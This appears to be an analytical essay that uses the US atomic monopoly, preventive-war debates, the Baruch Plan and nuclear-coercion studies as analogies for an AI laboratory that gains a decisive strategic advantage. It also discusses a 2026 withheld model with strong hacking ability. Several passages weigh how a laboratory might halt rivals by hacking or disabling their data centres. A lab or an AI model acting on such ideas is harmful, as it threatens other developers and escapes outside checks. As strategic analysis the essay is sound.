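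The American lead in bombs kept growing after the Soviet test ended the monopoly. Holloway reports that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs and was much further ahead than it had been during its monopoly. Similarly, the first laboratory to build an AGI could be the only one with the technology but have too few chips to run enough copies to overpower anyone.

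### What an attack would have achieved

Members of Grace's reading group disagreed in 2014 about whether the United States could have used its atomic monopoly to dominate the world. Joshua Fox suggested that it could have, by bombing Soviet cities with the few weapons it had in the first year and quickly making more. Lumifer doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and the loss of a few cities might only have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

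American officers had reached a similar conclusion in secret. At the request of the Secretary of Defense, a committee with two members each from the Army, Navy and Air Force studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, together about a quarter of the cities' population. It would also reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, with especially severe damage to oil refining.

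The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to critically weaken its leaders' control over the people. It expected most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight, because the bombing would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would gradually weaken it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly accepted these conclusions, but regarded the psychological ones as informed opinions on a subject nobody could evaluate firmly.

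Harmon and colleagues based these results on the assumption that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. The Joint Chiefs were separately studying how many bombers would reach their targets.

The committee nonetheless wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly and it would let the other Allied forces fight more easily and with fewer casualties. The officers thought the bomb would help to win a war but could not win one alone. The emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 was based on the same assumption. Under that plan, Holloway says, the Allies would lose Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. The fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that Moscow expected a similar war.

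It is therefore hard to call the monopoly a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. It might have become one if the United States had built bombs much faster and been willing to fight for years. Even then, the country would have relied on its army, navy and factories as well as its bombs. Grace pointed out that a small group would have struggled to dominate the world in the same way.

The United States might not have managed even the more limited aim of stopping the Soviet bomb project. It would have had to know where the important plants were, but the CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was wrong by several years. Bombing the plants might have delayed the project, but the Soviet Union could have rebuilt them. Preventing that for good would have taken inspectors or an occupying army, and probably a military victory first. So a lasting veto over the Soviet project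 would have required roughly the strength needed to defeat the Soviet Union. Modern AI projects may be easier to halt because they depend on a few chip suppliers.

To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to stop Britain, its closest ally, as well as the Soviet Union. Britain had contributed to the American project during the war and tested its own bomb in October 1952.

### Why the United States did not attack

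A preventive war is an attack on a rival that is growing stronger, whereas a pre-emptive war is an attack on one that seems about to strike. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes several senior officers who favoured preventive war. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped to evaluate the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, argued for preventive nuclear war in a classified 1948 memo. General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, was the main author of an official report claiming that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States. Destroying that force first would then count as self-defence.

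In December 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini tests, chaired by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended a similar change. It wanted the United States to revise its idea of aggression so that the country could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with the relevant passages in brackets and told President Truman that the decision was political and therefore his. They did not argue against the recommendation.

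The idea also had civilian supporters. Dialogue Review names the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study hosted on a US Defense Department website, adds Winston Churchill.

Two of the most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

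The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'?" covers the years from 1949 to 1954. A wasting asset loses value over time, as a military lead does when a rival is catching up. In those years the United States faced the leader's side of the commitment problem. Its lead gave it a stronger reason to attack than before, because it finally had hundreds of bombs and could see that the Soviet Union would eventually have them too.

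Trachtenberg thought scholars had underestimated how strongly the idea of preventive war tempted governments in the Cold War. In Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, a discussion of one of Trachtenberg's books, Richard Betts noted that Trachtenberg admitted his research had changed his mind, and thought he had become a little too sympathetic to the idea. But the strategist Bernard Brodie remembered the American advocates before 1950 as "a very small but earnest minority". Trachtenberg and Brodie could both be right if more people considered a preventive war than argued for one openly, and Anderson's dismissal gave other officers a good reason to keep quiet.

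Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile suggests that officials were unsure what would justify an attack, and that Americans were attached to the ideal of never striking first. *Historical Trends on Preemption* calls this moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason for restraint. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less adventurous than Hitler. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes Eisenhower's later objection to the number of deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

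It is hard to know how much the moral objections mattered, because there were practical objections too. If the Harmon committee was right, an attack would have killed millions of people and probably led to a long war in which the Soviet army overran much of Europe. Truman's restraint is therefore poor evidence of what a government would do if it could halt a rival's project quickly and without hurting anyone. It does show that a state can watch a hostile rival approach a dangerous technology for four years without attacking.

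The United States also tried to end the race by agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under the control of a United Nations agency. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on atomic matters, so that none could block its own punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Dialogue Review says the plan failed because Stalin recognized that the United States and its allies could outvote him. He was also unlikely to wait for a treaty, since he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. As he saw it, the plan would have stopped his project while the Americans kept their bombs for the time being and their friends held a majority on the body that enforced the rules. A laboratory that offered to give an international agency its power to halt rival AI projects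 would face the same suspicion, especially if it kept that power until the agency was ready.

### What the monopoly brought without being used

Holloway finds a more complicated pattern between 1945 and 1949 than the increased Soviet obedience we would expect if an unused advantage amounted to control. Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic bombs. His most open attempt to benefit from them came during the Berlin crisis in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe to signal that the United States would defend it. Those bombers had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

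Stalin expected the Americans to use their monopoly to pressure him, and decided to show no weakness. At the London foreign ministers' meeting in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviets would be more willing to compromise, but they were less willing. Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war and more stubborn in negotiations. The stubbornness is a good example of Dahl's negative power, since the Americans had hoped for the opposite.

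The bomb probably did help the United States to make commitments of its own, including the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. But it did not persuade Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan or abandon his own bomb, the concessions that would have preserved the monopoly. Truman's memoirs suggest that a threat to use the bomb drove Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), Truman never made the threat.

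The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have looked for this kind of influence over a longer period. *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, examines 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no military force. Countries with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and countries without them 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases.

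These figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for other factors, including the issues at stake and the balance of conventional forces, the predicted success rates were 29% with nuclear weapons and 41% without. The difference was not statistically significant, so they concluded only that nuclear weapons give no advantage. There were also just ten nuclear successes, and Perkovich notes that three of them were a single event, in which the United States, Britain and France jointly forced the Bosnian Serbs to withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo in 1994.

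Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result partly by the limits of nuclear weapons, which can destroy a city but can't capture one intact or rescue a hostage. Using them would also bring such severe international penalties that a threat to use them is hard to believe unless the threatening country's survival is at risk. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1982 but could not persuade Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands without a war, and the American arsenal did not help free the embassy hostages in Tehran.

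The study contains no direct evidence about the monopoly. It leaves out threats between countries already at war, such as the United States and Japan in 1945, and the earliest threat it lists by a nuclear-armed United States dates from 1961. The historical record is better evidence for the monopoly years than the statistics are.

Several critics have challenged Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics. Kroenig (2013), responding to their *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) on the blog Duck of Minerva, objected that some of the results implied that weak states were better at coercion than strong ones, which he took as a sign that something was wrong with the data. His own study, using a different collection of crises, found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that about 85% of the crises in that collection involved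 no coercive threat. Kyle Beardsley, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, questioned whether some of their findings depended on which state they had labelled the challenger.

Phil Arena, also on Duck of Minerva, raised a more basic objection. A success rate doesn't measure a state's strength, because stronger states can demand more. Suppose one state would win 80% of a disputed territory in a war and another would win 20%. The first demands 90% and the second demands 30%, and each has an even chance that its opponent will agree. Both succeed half the time, but the stronger state gets three times as much when it does. Arena suspected that the question can't be answered, because nobody has a good measure of who gets what. By his reasoning, a laboratory able to halt every rival might have its demands refused as often as a weaker one and still gain far more.

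Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that most of the threats in the study had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They count only ten cases since 1945 in which a country demanded a change and threatened a nuclear attack, openly or by implication, and judge about 30% of them successful. The ten cases include the American threat against Japan in 1945, which came as a surprise. Countries that know about an opponent's weapons can avoid a confrontation they expect to lose, so those that stay in tend to be determined. A country surprised by a new weapon has had no chance to avoid the confrontation, so a large nuclear advantage should make it more likely to give in.

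If Downes and Glaser are right, a laboratory might gain more from suddenly revealing a secret means of halting its rivals than from one that everyone had known about for years. One successful surprise is weak evidence, though, and Japan did not surrender until the United States had dropped two bombs. The laboratory's threats may also be more believable than the nuclear record suggests. Many people would doubt a threat to burn a city over a trade dispute but readily believe a threat to disable a data centre.

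### The withheld AI model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

Most people waited only about two months for a model of this class. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so they still did not get all of its abilities.

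In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A lead over the trend does not prove a lead over every competitor, since another laboratory might have had an equally good model that it had not announced. If the other leading models followed the trend, they would have caught up by about November. OpenAI's best public model did roughly tie Anthropic's that month, though on a broad index of abilities rather than on hacking alone.

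This was very far from a pivotal capability. Hacking alone might have interrupted some rivals' work, but it could not have kept every project halted, and Anthropic would have had no protection against the police if it had tried.

The episode shows that a company can withhold a valuable product for a couple of months when it thinks release would endanger other people. It is much weaker evidence that a company would refrain from halting a rival it feared. Anthropic gave up some sales, but it could keep developing its models, and no competitor gained a decisive lead in the meantime. A laboratory that could halt every rival might have to choose between halting them and being overtaken for good.

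Project Glasswing also used the model's hacking ability for defense. Each flaw a member fixed became harder for anyone to exploit, including Anthropic. A laboratory with a hidden way into its rivals' networks could similarly tell them how to close it. This would be more convincing than a promise, because the rivals could confirm the flaw and repair it themselves. They still could not tell whether the laboratory had kept another one secret.
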